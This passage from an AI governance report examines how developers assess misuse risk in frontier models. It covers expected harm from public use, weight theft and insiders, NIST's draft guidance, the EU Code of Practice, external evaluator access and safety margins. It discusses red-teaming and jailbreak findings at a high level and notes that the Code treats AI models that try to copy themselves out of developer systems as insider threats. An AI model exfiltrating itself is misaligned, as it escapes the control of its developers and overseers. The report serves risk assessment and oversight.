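| Theft | 1% | 60 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Insiders | 0.5% | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | 0.66 |

With the first set of numbers, public use accounts for a third of the expected harm. If theft is ten times less likely, that share rises to about 61 per cent, even though the model and its safeguards are unchanged. Two people could therefore agree on every API-level result and still disagree about whether those results cover most of the risk.

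More queries can't settle this disagreement, because the chance of theft depends on the developer's security and on who wants the weights, and the chance of misuse by insiders depends on the staff and the controls on them. In this example, public use makes up more than half of the total only if the chance of theft is below about one in 300. RAND's experts disagreed so much about what would stop a leading state that reasonable people could put the chance of theft above or below that figure.

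Suppose testers find a jailbreak in the public product, and the developer's repair halves the chance of public misuse. Expected harm in the sum above falls from 1.2 to 1.0, and even perfect public safeguards would leave 0.8. A test of a helpful-only version can provide evidence about the harm figures for all three routes. If the results justified halving each figure, the total would fall to 0.6. Both tests could use the same API, but the second would give the developer more evidence about theft and insiders.

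This calculation leaves out harm that a model causes by itself, and it treats the routes as separate when they may be connected. For example, a thief might publish the weights, which would let many more people misuse the model. The inputs are also far too uncertain to give a trustworthy total, so the calculation is more useful for finding out which inputs people disagree about.

### NIST's draft guidelines

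*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends a similar exercise that starts with "threat profiles". Each profile describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and the harm that could result. The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of that harm. One ability may need several profiles. NIST's example is automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a state might use in different ways.

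The NIST draft has a separate objective for theft, under which it advises developers to consider how skilled and motivated possible thieves are, including insiders, and to have specialists try to break in. It also recommends that developers build a model whose safety depends on secrecy only after they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and that they adjust or halt development if they learn that this risk has risen. Because this advice applies before any test of the finished model, it partly avoids the circularity in which a low test score leads to weak security. Developers still have to forecast what the model will be able to do, mainly from earlier models, and the forecast may be wrong.

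NIST also says that if an attacker could put more resources into drawing out the model's abilities than the evaluators did, the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the results. The developer can also compensate by giving the red team deeper access or an easier task.

NIST's draft suggests considering every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the weights themselves, and finding the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. If the team fails on the public interface but succeeds with a helpful-only version, the safeguards are protecting the public. If it succeeds only after fine-tuning, which requires at least AL2 access, the developer should worry more about theft and fine-tuning services. If it fails at every level, the developer has good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

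The guidelines are voluntary. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has more force. It sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety and security duties under the EU's AI Act. The July 2025 Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A developer that doesn't sign must comply with the Act in another way, and following the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance.

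The Code requires developers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" could. Its examples of methods include larger computing budgets, better tools and fine-tuning. The rule resembles the effort premise of the equal-access argument, but the relevant attacker depends on the scenario. If the scenario is weight theft, the developer has to match someone who can fine-tune the model freely. The Code leaves the number and detail of the scenarios to the developer's judgement, so a developer that considers only public misuse might do much less.

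The Code requires developers to give outside testers much more than public API access. Before release, qualified independent evaluators must test the model with adequate access, including, where appropriate, activations, gradients, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. After release, developers must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version, its chains of thought and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can provide this later access through an API, and it would let testers repeat their earlier tests on a helpful-only version. Developers normally can't delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

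A developer is exempt from outside testing before release in two cases. The first is when it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks the developer has reason to consider acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to make it more dangerous. This second exemption also removes the duty to give evaluators access after release.

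This second exemption is reasonable for minor updates, which would otherwise use up scarce testing time. But light-weight benchmarks are probably among the tests most likely to miss an ability that appears only with good tools or a large token budget. Samwald and colleagues ask for a wide safety margin in the comparison, but this helps only if the developer chooses the margin well.

The Code covers theft in a separate commitment, which requires each developer to name the attackers its security is meant to stop. These include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, similar to the attackers RAND's SL3 should stop. They also include insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems. The commitment doesn't mention states, although they could count as "other expected threat actors".

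The security commitment exempts a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. This is sound because a thief would gain little from weights worse than those anyone can download. But the exemption doesn't specify which capabilities the developer should compare. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but fell behind on a long one, so whether a model is exempt could depend on the choice of test.

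Developers must also report to the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules. Their reports compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when "fully elicited", much like the paired results that Bowen and colleagues proposed. They also describe the access that outside evaluators received. The public gets at most a summary, so readers outside the office may still not know which version of the model the evaluators tested.

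Developers' evaluations seem to cover less than the Code's text does. The Code's definition of a model generally includes its most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from October 2026, found that biological risk evaluations have mostly focused on standard external deployment and have covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. GovAI made evaluating those programmes one of its five priorities. It also mentioned a revised Code as a possible future step, which suggests that the 2025 text was still in force.

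### What the law added in 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require changes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can request this access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. Developers therefore no longer decide alone how closely outsiders can examine their models.

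Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their security and risk assessment in response. These questions cover harm during testing and internal use, which tests of public products would miss. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the EU to develop ways to check developers' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.

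The European Commission also plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to its October *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Its *Call for participants* announced a January 2027 workshop on embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. The call includes questions about what access would be appropriate and on what grounds a developer could delay publication, so the Commission has apparently not settled either issue.

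### When to test again

The Code requires a developer to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that explanation. An outside team can attach a similar list to its results. At least five kinds of events should lead to new tests.

| Event | Claim it puts in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuning service | Customers can't get this help | Test through the service before it opens |
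| Looser tier for approved customers | The same claim, for the people in that tier | Test the tier separately and check how the developer vets its members |
| Security breach | No test claim directly, but theft becomes more likely | Find out whether anyone copied the weights, and run any missing fine-tuning tests |
| Release of the weights | Any claim that relies on safeguards | Test a fine-tuned version before publication |
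| Marked gain in elicitation | The model lacks this ability; theft would not be catastrophic | Repeat the old tests with the new technique on a helpful-only version |

The developer decides when to open a fine-tuning service, add a looser tier or publish weights, so it can run the tests first. When a deliberate change to a model calls for an updated report, the Code requires the developer to run the tests and finish the report before the changed model reaches the market.

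Breaches and new techniques come without advance notice. The Code requires a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. Testing the model again after a theft can show governments and software companies which attacks to prepare for.

The development of a better technique is the easiest event to overlook, because nothing changes at the company that built the model. The Code lists material improvements in evaluation methods among the grounds for updating a report. This partly closes the gap left by OpenAI's exception for models whose capabilities have not changed, though someone still has to decide which improvements are material.

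A developer could decide in advance how large an improvement would call for a full new evaluation, then rerun a small, fixed set of tasks on older models whenever a promising technique appears. Suppose it considers seven-hour hacking tasks dangerous and has measured a time horizon of one hour. A technique that raises the horizon to about 2.6 hours uses up half of the margin on a logarithmic scale, since another 2.6-fold increase would bring it to about seven hours. The developer could set its threshold there.

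### How large a margin the evidence supports

Samwald and colleagues require a safety margin between a model's measured ability and the dangerous level. The margin must allow for abilities that testers missed, later improvements and failures of safeguards. NIST recommends a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. Neither gives a number for the margin.

For hacking tests with 2.5 million tokens per task, UK AISI's results support a margin of about seven times on the time horizon. The margin can be smaller if testers have already used a larger budget. If the developer also expects better agent software to double the horizon again, the combined margin would be about 14 times, though the two gains may overlap. A developer using a margin that wide would restrict even more models that never become dangerous.

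The evidence suggests that the margin for fine-tuning varies too much to justify a single figure for all models. On hacking tests, a few percentage points might be enough for a model like gpt-oss whose helpful-only version testers had examined. For one model that Che and colleagues tested, the gap between the best prompt and fine-tuning was 38 points.

Applying a margin to an API-level score is no substitute for testing a helpful-only version of the model. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused them, and multiplying that score by seven would still give zero. Adding a fixed number of points would be arbitrary, because the score doesn't show how many of the questions the model could have answered correctly if it hadn't refused.

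Critics can fairly object that margins are guesses. A developer under commercial pressure could choose the margin after seeing the score, so that its model passes. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers choose what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these decisions as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

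Leaving out the margin is also a guess, because it assumes that the testers found everything the model could do. UK AISI's results with larger token budgets show how wrong that assumption can be. A developer can make its guess easier to check by setting the margin before the test, publishing its reasons, and later reporting whether the margin was large enough.

The Code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the things a margin should reflect, which suggests one way to improve these guesses over time. Che and colleagues made a small check of this kind when they tested their estimates against an unfamiliar prompt attack, and the estimates were high enough for 92 per cent of the models. A developer could keep a similar record for its own models, but it would need many retests. Even if a margin had been large enough in all of 20 independent retests, its true failure rate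 could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and that figure assumes that future techniques will resemble past ones.
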